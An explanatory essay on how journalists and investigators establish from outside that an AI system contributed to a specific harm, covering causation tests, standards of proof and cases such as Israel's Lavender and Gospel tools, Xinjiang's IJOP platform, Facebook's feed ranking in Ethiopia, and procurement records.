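# Establishing from outside that an AI system contributed to a specific harm

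## What has to be shown and how firmly

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets, police forces use it to match faces, and anyone with a laptop can use it to imitate a voice. When a strike kills civilians, police jail the wrong person or a fake recording spreads, outsiders may ask whether an AI system played a part. The deployer (the body that used the system) and the developer (the company that made the system or the model inside it) are best placed to answer. Either may hold a log, the system's record of what it received, what it produced and when. Journalists, human rights groups and UN missions seldom see one. They rely on leaks, contracts, wreckage, court files and open-source investigation, which uses material anyone can obtain, such as satellite images, video, social media posts and public registers.

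Many of the military cases concern decision-support systems, software that gathers data and recommends or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person choosing that target. The difference matters for proof because an autonomous weapon carries at least some of its electronics to the scene, where someone may recover them, while a decision-support system stays in a headquarters and leaves nothing there to recover. The person using a decision-support system may also have followed its output, overruled it or never looked at it before the strike.

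### The chain of claims

A system contributed to a harm if its output was one of the things that brought the harm about, whether or not the harm would have happened without it. To support that for one strike or one arrest, an outsider has to establish a series of claims:

1. The harm happened, and a known actor caused it.
2. That actor had the system.
3. The system was in use for that task at that time.
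4. Its output entered this particular decision.
5. The output made a difference.
6. A named company supplied the part that mattered.

Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the next. For example, a procurement record shows that a ministry bought a product, and a news outlet then reports that the ministry used it. Or a general might praise a targeting tool at a conference, and a campaigner might cite the praise as evidence that the tool was used in a particular strike.

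The basic facts of a harm can remain in dispute even after the attacker has admitted the attack. The United States declared its airstrikes on al-Qaim, in western Iraq, on 3 February 2024. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm from military action, found reports of up to three civilian deaths there. Two of the dead were named as Abdul Rahman Al-Rawi and Sattar Al-Jughaifi, and most sources said neither man belonged to an armed group. One source listed both among the "martyrs" of a brigade, so Airwars included them only in the upper figure of its casualty range. US forces also attributed some of the damage to a secondary explosion after the strike. The victims' status and part of the physical cause were therefore in dispute before anyone had asked whether software played a role.

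The difference between having a tool and using it on someone is easier to see in police work. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), on Iran, investigators wrote that new facial recognition software had "reportedly" been installed at the gate of a Tehran university to check whether women students wore the compulsory headscarf. This is weak evidence, and only of possession. They also noted that courts had sentenced women on the basis of "pictures submitted by the police". That phrase doesn't establish whether software or an officer recognised the woman, or whether a passer-by sent in a photograph.

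The same investigators learned more about another tool, Nazer, because they obtained a copy. Nazer is a mobile application through which the police and vetted members of the public report unveiled women in vehicles. The user can enter the place, time and licence plate, and the application flags the car to the police and triggers a warning text to its owner. A copy of the application shows how it works and who may use it. To show that it led to a particular woman losing her car, an investigator would still want the text she received or the police record of the report. Nothing in this description of Nazer requires AI, but the same would apply to a tool that used it.

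The claim about a company is also difficult to prove, because a targeting platform may come from one firm, the model inside it from a second, and the data from the military itself. Proof that the first firm sold the platform does not establish whose component produced the bad recommendation.

### Three tests of causation

Whether an output "made a difference" depends on the test for causation, and lawyers use more than one. In an invented case, a military database lists a building as a weapons store. The armed group left three years ago and a clinic moved in, but nobody corrected the entry. A ranking tool sorts several hundred candidate sites and places this one near the top. An officer with less than a minute for each site approves it without opening the recent satellite image that shows the clinic, and the strike kills eleven people.

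Numbers make the tests easier to tell apart, though nobody really keeps such a tally. Suppose the officer, in her hurry, approves any site whose case adds up to 10 points. With more time she would have opened the image and refused the site however many points it had, so her haste is a cause on any of the tests. The remaining question is whether the ranking is also a cause.

In the first case, a stale database entry is worth 6 points and a high ranking 5, so the total is 11. Without the ranking, it would be 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as by far the dominant one in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Under that test, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The harm here would not have happened without the ranking, so the ranking was a cause. The stale entry was a cause for the same reason.

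If an informant's tip, equally out of date and worth 5 points, is added to the ranking and the database entry, the total rises to 16 and any two of the three items reach 10. The officer would then still approve the strike if any one of them were removed. On the but-for test, none of the three caused the strike, which is hard to believe when the three errors together persuaded her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts do impose liability in such cases, despite the result of the but-for test.

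The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a repair, under which a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). The set must consist of conditions that were actually present and that were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without the factor. The database entry and the ranking make 11 points together, which is enough, while the entry alone makes only 6, so the ranking counts as a cause. The entry and the tip are causes by the same reasoning. Fumerton and Kress (2001) judged that critics had not undermined the central thrust of Wright's theory. Philosophers have continued to refine it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, combined it with a separate condition that the cause make a counterfactual difference.

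Suppose finally that the officer pays the tool little attention, so that its ranking adds 1 point to the entry's 6 and the tip's 5. No group of these conditions needs the ranking to reach 10. The ranking and the entry make 7, the ranking and the tip make 6, and the entry and the tip already make 11 without the ranking. The NESS test now gives the same result as the but-for test, that the ranking was not a cause.

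A third test, material contribution, may give a different answer. It goes back to *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw*, a Scottish case about a worker with a lung disease that the House of Lords decided in 1956. *Bailey survives Bermuda* (Goodhead, 2016) recounts that the disease came from silica dust that built up gradually in the man's lungs, only some of which was "guilty dust", meaning dust for which his employer was at fault. In *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), the Court of Appeal of Bermuda had reasoned that a negligent delay in treatment need not have caused the patient's injury so long as it contributed materially to it, and the Privy Council dismissed the hospital's appeal. If adding more than a trivial amount to the total is enough, a ranking worth 1 point in 12 arguably qualifies.

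It is not settled whether the test is this generous. Bailey (2018), in *'Material contribution' after Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, notes that the Privy Council treated these as cases where a court could conclude that the whole of the exposure or delay had caused the harm, with no change to the but-for test. Bailey questions whether that is so. On the Privy Council's view, the ranking would presumably not count as a cause whenever the other items were enough to cause the harm without it.

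| Points toward the 10 needed | But-for | NESS | Material contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 6, ranking 5 | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Entry 6, tip 5, ranking 5 | Not a cause | Cause | Cause, if adding to the total is enough |
| Entry 6, tip 5, ranking 1 | Not a cause | Not a cause | Arguably a cause, if adding to the total is enough |

An outsider will rarely know which row describes the real case, because the weights exist only in the officer's mind. But the table helps in judging official replies. If a military replies that its analysts had already nominated the building by hand, it has answered only the but-for question. The tool may still have contributed if the officer relied on its output.

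The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of Anglo-American law describes two other relevant rules. Under the first, a later person's act breaks the causal chain only if, among other things, that person acted independently of any motive the earlier party supplied and with great culpability, usually intent and sometimes recklessness. An officer who approved a site because it stood near the top of the list acted on a reason the tool supplied, and haste looks more like negligence, which is not enough to break the chain. Under the second rule, which favors the toolmaker, courts occasionally refuse liability where the harm depended on the defendant's act but not on what was wrong with the act. If the tool ranked the building correctly given the false entry, a flawless tool would have ranked it in the same place, so the tool's output contributed to the harm but no defect in the tool did.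 Whether the developer should answer for that contribution is a separate question, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights use "cause" and "contribute" in their own sense when addressing it.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how sure an investigator or court must be before stating a finding. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means that no sensible alternative explanation remains. Civil courts in England and many other places decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. UN fact-finding missions usually use "reasonable grounds to believe". This standard has no agreed percentage, but it is lower than the criminal standard, and lawyers generally place it below the balance of probabilities too.

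The United Nations' manual *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* describes the standards of proof that past missions used. The commission on North Korea wanted a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, from which "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person would have reason to believe" that an incident had occurred. The 2011 mission on Libya instead used the balance of probabilities. The manual puts the 2010 mission on Israel's attack on an aid flotilla in the same class, though that mission's members wrote that they had to feel "sure of their conclusions", which sounds much stricter. Because the labels are this loose, journalists should also follow the manual's advice to state and explain the standard they use.

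The bar is lower partly because missions have broader mandates than trials, which decide the guilt of individuals, a contrast Aksenova and Bergsmo draw. Missions also cannot compel answers. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), again on Iran, records that the government replied to 12 of 44 requests for information, and that none of the replies included the underlying material. Where the investigators could not meet even their own standard, they called for more investigation and made no finding. They also did not name an attacker for the missile that hit a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, though they gave a reported death toll.

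Whatever the standard, a chain of claims is less certain than any single claim in it. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure of each of the six claims, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all six hold is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. At 80% for each claim, it falls to about 26%. To get the whole chain past 50%, the investigator needs to be a little over 89% sure of each claim. Courts commonly test each element separately, which hides this drop in certainty. A reporter who writes that a company's AI killed a family is asserting all six claims.

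### Grading claims and keeping the evidence

Airwars has its own scale for grading reports of civilian harm, set out in its *Methodology*. An incident is "Confirmed" when a specific belligerent has accepted responsibility. It is "Fair" when two or more credible sources report it and a belligerent's action nearby on that date is likely or confirmed, and "Weak" when the claim rests on a single source, even one with photographs and the victims' details. It is "Contested" when there are competing claims of responsibility, as when both Russian and US-led aircraft might have carried out an attack in Syria. "Discounted" covers incidents where the dead were demonstrably combatants, where another party was most likely responsible, or where there was probably no civilian harm. "No civilian harm reported" covers strikes that drew no claim of civilian harm.

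Airwars calls these grades provisional. They cover only the harm and who did it, which is narrower than someone investigating AI might assume. A "Confirmed" strike is one that a military has accepted responsibility for, but the grade doesn't indicate how that military chose the target. Airwars is similarly cautious about location. If a report names a school but no imagery shows the strike there, Airwars records only a nearby landmark instead of an "Exact Location", because the munition may have landed next door.

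The main reference for handling digital material is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It divides an investigation into six phases, which often repeat: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis.

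While searching, investigators should write down the question they want to answer, what they know, what they assume, and which search terms and engines led to useful material. Before saving an item, they should consider whether it is relevant, looks reliable and is likely to disappear. If it may disappear, as a supplier's web page about a military client might, they should capture the best available version at once and finish checking it later.

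OHCHR's minimum for material that may go to court is the web address, the page's HTML source code and a full-page capture showing the date and time. It is good practice to add embedded files and metadata, the surrounding comments, the name of the person who collected the item, and a hash value. A hash is a string of characters computed from a file. Altering the file changes the hash, so a matching hash shows that the copy in court is the copy the investigator saved. Investigators then keep one evidentiary copy untouched, analyze working copies, and maintain a chain of custody, a dated record of everyone who has held the item and what they did with it.

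To verify material, investigators check the source (who posted it, with what record and what interests), the file (its metadata and any sign of editing) and the content, for instance by matching buildings to a map or estimating the time of day from shadows. The written report should include evidence against its findings and any gaps that could affect them.

These measures protect evidence against forgery, loss and error, but they don't let an investigator infer one claim in the chain from another. Even a perfectly preserved and authenticated sales brochure proves only that a company advertised a product.

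### From a campaign to one strike

The most tempting shortcut is to rely on a true statement about a whole campaign. In a hypothetical war with 1,000 strikes, the attacker has, unusually, published how often it used its targeting system. It used the system in 100 of the 400 strikes on fixed sites such as buildings and bridges (25%) and in 540 of the 600 strikes on moving targets (90%), for a total of 640 strikes out of 1,000.

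A bombed house is a fixed site, and the chance that the system was involved in a strike on a fixed site is 25%. A journalist investigating the house might instead report the figure for the whole campaign, 64%, which would meet the balance of probabilities. But that figure is high because it includes moving targets, which have no bearing on the house.

25% may not be the right number either. Suppose that 300 of the fixed sites came from a list drawn up before the war, and the system was used in 15 of those strikes, while the other 100 sites were new, and the system was used in 85. The chance that the system was used is then 5% for a house on the old list and 85% for a newly found one. Each further detail about the target can change the estimate a lot, and an outsider seldom has figures for the group that best matches the target. This is probably part of the reason courts have been reluctant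 to decide a case on group statistics alone.

The starting figure also affects the conclusion drawn from later evidence. Suppose a leaked message shows that the house went from nomination to approval in under ten minutes, and that such speed is three times as common in strikes with the system as in strikes without it. Someone who began at 64% would now be about 84% sure, while someone who began at 25% would be 50% sure, because tripling odds of 1 to 3 makes them even.

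Strikes in real campaigns are also hard to count consistently. Airwars points out that the US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria used "strike" both for one weapon dropped on a single vehicle and for dozens of weapons dropped by several aircraft on one compound. A percentage of "strikes" that involved AI could therefore mean different things, depending on whether the system had to inform every weapon in a strike or only one.

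Even for a moving target, the 90% figure in the example covers only whether the system was used, not any later step in the chain. In some of those 540 strikes, the officer may have picked the target before the system returned its list.

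## Insiders and leaked documents

People who have worked with a system can describe which tool they opened, how long they looked at its output and what their superiors told them to do with it. Some also pass on slides, code or internal counts. Their accounts and documents are often an outsider's only evidence that the system's output was used in decisions. This evidence mostly covers routine use, because an officer who approved dozens of targets a day can describe the procedure far better than they can describe any one target.

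### The Gospel and Lavender

In November 2023 the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call, which publishes in Hebrew, reported on the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a decision-support system that recommends structures for the Israeli army to bomb. According to Common Dreams, the outlets interviewed seven current and former intelligence officials, including some who had taken part in the war in Gaza. They also used official statements, data and interviews with Palestinians. In an extract that Longreads (2023) published, a former intelligence officer calls the result a "mass assassination factory". The reporter, Yuval Abraham, wrote that the software appeared to have contributed to the destruction, along with wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on expected civilian deaths.

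The army had advertised the Gospel, so its existence was never in doubt. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation cites a press release of 2 November 2023 in which the army credited the tool with helping to bomb 12,000 targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, had boasted that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day. Kohavi had promoted such tools and had reason to exaggerate, but the tool's critics agree with him about its speed.

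The second investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), was published in April 2024 and drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets for assassination. They described a program called Lavender, which learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. Other software, including a tool called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family home.

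The article's best-known figure is 37,000, the number of Palestinians whom Lavender had marked as suspected militants. Four of the six officers supplied it. B., a senior officer, described it as a peak and said the number rose and fell with the threshold. The figure does not measure how many people the army attacked or killed.

The figure of 20 seconds comes from B. alone and describes his own routine. He spent that time checking that the target was a man, because the army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake. Estimating the expected civilian deaths was a separate step, so the time between a rating and a bomb was longer than 20 seconds.

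The 10% error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender would have marked 3,700 of them wrongly. But B. also said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, where a higher share of errors is likely. For example, if 27,000 people were above the original threshold with an error rate of 10%, and lowering it added 10,000 people with an error rate of 30%, there would be 5,700 errors, or about 15%.

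The sample also missed some errors. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. Checking whether a listed name belonged to a Hamas member would not catch these mistakes. It is also unclear what counted as correct, because "affiliation with Hamas" can include people outside its military wing. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers.

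Lavender could also have contributed to civilian deaths without making an error, if it correctly marked a militant and the army then bombed his house and killed his children too. For some strikes, the officers' account supports a finding that Lavender met the stricter but-for test. B. said that the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. If only Lavender had brought a man to the army's attention, the army would not have bombed his home without it.

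The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account, telling the Guardian that the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

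The reply about directives and the officers' testimony could both be true, since a directive may require an examination that tired staff under pressure don't carry out. The denial of prediction is harder to reconcile with what Israeli officers had said in public.

### What others could confirm

Human Rights Watch (2024) compared the press reports with material from the army itself. The army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had a chief of data science and AI who gave a presentation in February 2023 about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The presentation also disclosed that the tool uses positive unlabeled learning. The algorithm receives a list of people the army already suspects and unlabelled data on a large population. It identifies features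 the suspects share and searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. The algorithm has no list of confirmed civilians to learn from, so it is difficult to tell how often it flags civilians by mistake.

A book by Yossi Sariel, who later commanded the unit, describes a similar "target machine". It lists membership of a chat group with a suspected militant and frequent changes of phone or address among the things that could raise suspicion. Three people familiar with the systems gave the Washington Post nearly the same list. The book had been in print since 2021, so the match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, but these people also confirmed that Lavender gave each person a score.

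Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the army had a tool with the function of Where's Daddy?, but it confirmed no other technical details. It could not document when or where the army used any of the tools, or how much officers combined them with other intelligence.

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents, and its sources partly supported the earlier account of human checks. Two people said that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people with no corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. But the Post also reported that vetting recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender took between three minutes and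 five hours, and even three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. The accounts may concern different units, weeks or ranks of target. Nobody outside the army knows what share of targets received each level of checking.

This evidence firmly establishes that Lavender existed and scored people. It is more likely than not that officers approved some targets based on its output with almost no further checking in the first weeks of the war. The figure of 37,000 is less certain, because it comes from four anonymous people who spoke to one reporting team, and the army denies that such a list existed. The 20 seconds should be quoted only as one officer's description of his own work. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, is stricter and holds that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the army's systems. That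 is true of the details, but the army's own lecture lets outsiders judge more than the paper allows.

The Post also found that intelligence reports for senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. This obstacle would remain even if the army opened its files. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former senior official doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew where a recommendation came from. A commander might therefore testify, honestly but wrongly, that he had never relied on AI.

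The New York Times later interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for a December 2024 investigation, including more than 25 who had helped to select and vet targets, as Country News reported. The army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October 2023. That supports what Abraham's sources had said about looser limits on civilian deaths, but a change in policy doesn't show what any software did.

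One soldier told the Post about a program more directly connected to particular strikes. His unit had to estimate how many civilians remained in an area of northern Gaza before about 50 buildings there were bombed. The program counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, divided by the number of people thought to live in the district, and showed green if the result was 25% or less. A commander then decided whether to bomb. Suppose 1,000 people normally live in a district and 600 are still there, but many are children or have no power to charge a phone, so the tower registers only 240 phones. The program would show 24% and a green light even though 60% of the residents were still there. In June 2025 +972 Magazine reported that the army was using an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate to declare neighbourhoods empty, and that strikes on those areas had killed hundreds of civilians within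 weeks.

The largest recent body of testimony is in *NAZA*, an Israeli-made film. According to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026), the film uses conversations with 24 military or intelligence whistleblowers, who spoke on condition that the film-makers protect their identities. The army rejected their testimony. These witnesses, like most of the earlier ones, are anonymous, so a viewer cannot tell whether some of them had already spoken to +972 or the Post. Adding six, a dozen and 24 together could therefore count the same person twice.

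Writers have used the accumulated evidence to draw conclusions about the AI system and the bombing campaign as a whole, which does not require showing how the army chose any one house. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI generated targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, 2026) discusses an analysis that concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

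### Police code and a weekly count in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with a large Uyghur Muslim population, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It gathers data from checkpoints, phones, cameras and officials' home visits, and lists people for investigation. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that connects officials to the platform. It worked with Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer the app, turning the finished program back into something close to readable source code.

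The app had fields for details as minor as a person's height and blood type. It prompted officials to look out for people who used too much electricity, avoided the front door or seldom socialised with neighbours, and it flagged 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. It also sent officials the names of people to investigate, with the reason for each alert, and officials entered the results. Some of the rules were simple conditional statements. For instance, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the app could prompt an official to investigate the driver. Such a rule needs no machine learning, and it is uncertain how much of the wider platform counts as AI.

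Code like this is good evidence of a system's design, because it shows what officials could enter and what kinds of orders they could receive. But the central platform ran on police computers that the investigators could not access, and the app contained no record of what happened to the people it named.

A leaked document supplied part of the missing evidence. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, classified Chinese government papers on the detention camps and the platform. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention, together about two thirds of those flagged.

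A document of this kind is rare because it combines an intelligence office's record of whom its software flagged with a prison's or air force's record of whom it held or bombed, and organisations usually keep these records apart. Someone has to request both figures together, normally a manager checking that subordinates act on the alerts, and another person has to leak the document. No equivalent has surfaced for Lavender. An Israeli bulletin in the same form would give the number of people marked in a week, the number whose homes the air force bombed and the number analysts removed from the list.

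The bulletin shows that mass detentions followed the app's alerts, which the code alone could not establish. The code in turn supports the bulletin's authenticity. The Chinese embassy in London dismissed the cables as fabrication, but a forger would have had to invent a procedure that fitted an app Human Rights Watch had acquired separately and analysed months earlier. Together, the code and the bulletin make it very likely that the platform's output contributed to detentions on a large scale.

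The bulletin's figures do not identify anyone or show how many of the 15,683 people the police would have detained anyway. In December 2020 Human Rights Watch described a later leak, a police list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture that gave reasons for each detention. One woman, whom it called Ms. T, was on the list because the platform had flagged her for calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. The list links the platform's output to one person's detention, and the call confirmed a detail of that record independently of the police. Very little of the evidence about Gaza links a system's output so closely to a specific person.

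Leaked code can give a false impression of who made a system. Human Rights Watch at first reported that the app used facial recognition from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. It corrected the report after further inspection showed that the Face++ code in the app did not work. A company's code in a program is weak evidence that the company's product did anything, and even weaker evidence that the company knew of the use.

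### Facebook's papers and the killing of Meareg Amare

The third case concerns a ranking system whose makers had studied its harms. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to US regulators and Congress, and news organisations obtained copies. The documents cover a 2018 change to how Facebook ordered posts in users' feeds. The Wall Street Journal reported from them that the new formula gave one point for a "like", five for a reaction or a simple reshare, and up to 30 for a substantial comment. Posts likely to score highly moved up the feed.

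Under this formula, a post with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while one with ten likes and 20 long, angry comments would earn 610. Facebook's own researchers warned that reshared material contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation and violent content. Other papers concerned Ethiopia, where war had broken out in November 2020 between the federal government and forces from the Tigray region. Staff reported that armed groups were using the platform to incite violence against ethnic minorities and that the company's countermeasures were inadequate.

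Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in Ethiopia's Amhara region. In October 2021, posts on a Facebook page with about 50,000 followers showed his picture and made accusations against him. His son, Abrham Meareg, reported the posts to Facebook. On 3 November, gunmen killed the professor outside his home. Amnesty International investigated the case in *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) and concluded from interviews and the internal papers that Facebook's ranking had amplified hatred against Tigrayans and that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had contributed to abuses in the war. Meta responded to such criticism by saying that its rules forbid incitement and that it employs people with local knowledge to enforce them.

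The son sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022, together with an Amnesty researcher and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. Meta moderated content for the region from Nairobi through a contractor. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it had jurisdiction to hear the case, but it did not decide whether the ranking system had any part in the death.

To establish that part, the claimants would have to trace the posts from the feed to the killers. A follower of the page might have seen them because the formula ranked them highly, because he visited the page himself, or because a friend sent him a screenshot. Only Meta's delivery records would show which. The claimants would also need evidence that the gunmen, or whoever sent them, had seen the posts and acted on them. Colleagues and neighbours already knew who the professor was and where he lived, and Tigrayans in the region were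 in danger that autumn regardless of what appeared on Facebook.

A memo about the 2018 formula is also imperfect evidence about the feed of October 2021, because Facebook adjusted the formula repeatedly and in 2020 cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Facebook's failure to remove the posts after the son reported them is easier to prove, but it is a failure of moderation, so it would support a claim against the company without showing that the ranking system's output contributed. The papers and Amnesty's research thus make a strong case that Facebook knew of a general danger in Ethiopia, but a much weaker case that its ranking led these particular men to the house.

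### Testing a witness or a leak

Abraham described his sourcing rules in the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. For a serious claim that rests on testimony alone, he wants at least three sources, often four or five, and has sometimes had 12. An authentic document, image or message group can be enough without them.

The number of sources matters less than whether they are independent. Suppose each of three officers has a 20% chance of being wrong about a rule. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 cubed, or 0.8%. If all three heard about the rule from the same colleague, the chance is still 20%. Abraham finds many of his sources by asking one person to introduce him to another. This is probably unavoidable in a secret organisation, but it raises the risk that his sources know the same people and have heard the same rumours.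 An interviewer can reduce that risk by asking each person how they know. "I checked the voice and approved the target" is direct knowledge, while "everyone in the unit did it" may be hearsay.

Motive is the next thing to check. In the Global Investigative Journalism Network's account, *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham distinguishes whistleblowers who believe they took part in crimes from people who see nothing wrong with what they did. The first group has more reason to exaggerate the machine's role, if only because it is easier to say that software chose the victims. In the Lavender article, B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, and another source defended accepting the system's errors to save time. When a source who admires the system and one who criticizes it describe the same minimal check, a shared grievance cannot explain their agreement. The same questions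 about motive apply to the anonymous officials who spoke to reporters about the school strike in Minab.

Anonymity makes it harder for readers to apply these tests. The Post's soldier had good reason to stay anonymous, since describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Israeli outlets must also submit new information on security matters to a military censor and may not reveal what the censor removed. Abraham sometimes collects extra testimonies so that a story can survive losing two or three. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, told GIJN that censors blocked 613 articles outright in 2023 and interfered with more than 2,700, and that both figures more than doubled in 2024. He said journalists also avoid subjects they expect the censor to stop. If an Israeli report leaves out an event, the omission is therefore poor evidence that the event did not happen,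 and the censor's clearance does not confirm that the rest of the report is true.

One way to authenticate a leaked document is to compare its contents with facts that a forger would have struggled to know or would not have thought to fake. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the Israeli army's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed population figures, the surnames of large families, the number of attacks and the presence of Israeli troops. Human Rights Watch mapped the troop positions, and they matched the front line of mid-November 2023. The data also resembled press descriptions of the army's evacuation monitoring system, but Human Rights Watch wrote that it could not definitively confirm the data's origin or use. A file on an army website that matches the army's movements is probably genuine, but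 its authenticity alone doesn't establish that officers consulted it before a strike.

An organisation's reply can authenticate a leak, sometimes unintentionally. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported in August 2025 on figures from a classified database of militants. The army confirmed that the database existed and, in its first statement, did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same figures, the army said it wanted to rephrase its answer and called the figures incorrect, without giving correct ones. The first answer is stronger evidence, because a press office that had found the figures false would have had good reason to say so at once. An organisation's actions can also authenticate a leak, as when Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200 after reports on the unit's use of its cloud.

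### Getting from a rule to one event

Abraham told GIJN that his reporting focuses more on protocols, the rules that commanders send down, than on what individual soldiers do. Insiders are well placed to prove a protocol, because many people follow it and any of them can confirm it. Far fewer people know about a single strike. Abraham says in the podcast that he would need at least three people who knew about the strike and about the number of civilian deaths the army had authorised for it. He has found such sources for attacks on senior Hamas commanders such as Ibrahim Biari and Ayman Nofal.

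Lavender is least likely to have mattered in the strikes on commanders, since Israeli intelligence already knew who they were. The typical Lavender target was a junior man whom few officers would remember. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes, and a witness who can't recall any of their names can still say truthfully that Lavender chose most of them.

The register of militants shows what kind of record is needed. It contained 47,653 names and listed about 8,900 as dead or probably dead. The total death toll at the time was 53,000, so the outlets calculated that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. According to a source familiar with the register, each entry for a person the army was sure it had killed included a specific piece of intelligence to justify that status. The outlets obtained the totals but not the names or the attached intelligence.

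Even a full entry might not show how the army chose its target. The sources said the register's list of names came from internal Hamas and Islamic Jihad documents that the army had acquired. A man could therefore have been both on that list and above Lavender's threshold, and either might have been enough for an officer to approve the strike. An investigator would need to know which of the two the officer had seen, and when.

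## Contracts, budgets and company records

Armies and police forces buy most of what they use, which leaves records in offices that have nothing to do with targeting, such as procurement agencies, finance ministries, customs services and stock market regulators. Outsiders can read many of these records without an inside source. The records mostly help establish the second claim in the chain, that the actor had the system, and when the actor acquired it.

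### Following a purchase

The best worked example of the method comes from Tech Inquiry, a small American non-profit led by Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist. In *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Poulson (2020) analysed all public US federal contract and subcontract data over four and a half years to rank technology companies by their work for the armed forces, law enforcement and diplomats. The large companies ranked higher than their reputations suggested. Breaking Defense (2020) noted that HP, IBM and Microsoft were ahead of Palantir and Anduril, which openly seek military work.

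An investigator searching contract records starts by listing the names under which a company's software may be sold. Palantir contracts with the US government through a subsidiary called Palantir USG, and a lot of commercial software reaches the Pentagon through resellers, so searching only for the brand will miss sales. The investigator looks up each name on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, and notes the award numbers. An award number is often more useful than the description beside it, which may be only a few words long, because the same number appears on later amendments and can lead to the original tender. The tender may include a statement of work setting out what the software must do.

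Subcontracts matter a great deal in military AI. Google worked on Project Maven, the US military programme that builds AI for targeting, through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, so a search for awards made directly to Google would not have found the work. The public learned of it in 2018 because Google employees objected. In *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*, Poulson (2021) released an open-source system that adds subcontract data to the main awards. Forbes reported from Tech Inquiry's research that Amazon and Microsoft had received about $50 million in Maven work after Google left. However, the main contractor has to report only the firms it hires directly, so a model supplier two levels down can be missing from the records.

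The Pentagon's yearly budget requests to Congress describe each programme and the money planned for it, so they can reveal a system years before anyone signs a contract. But Congress may then cut the money, or the programme may fail.

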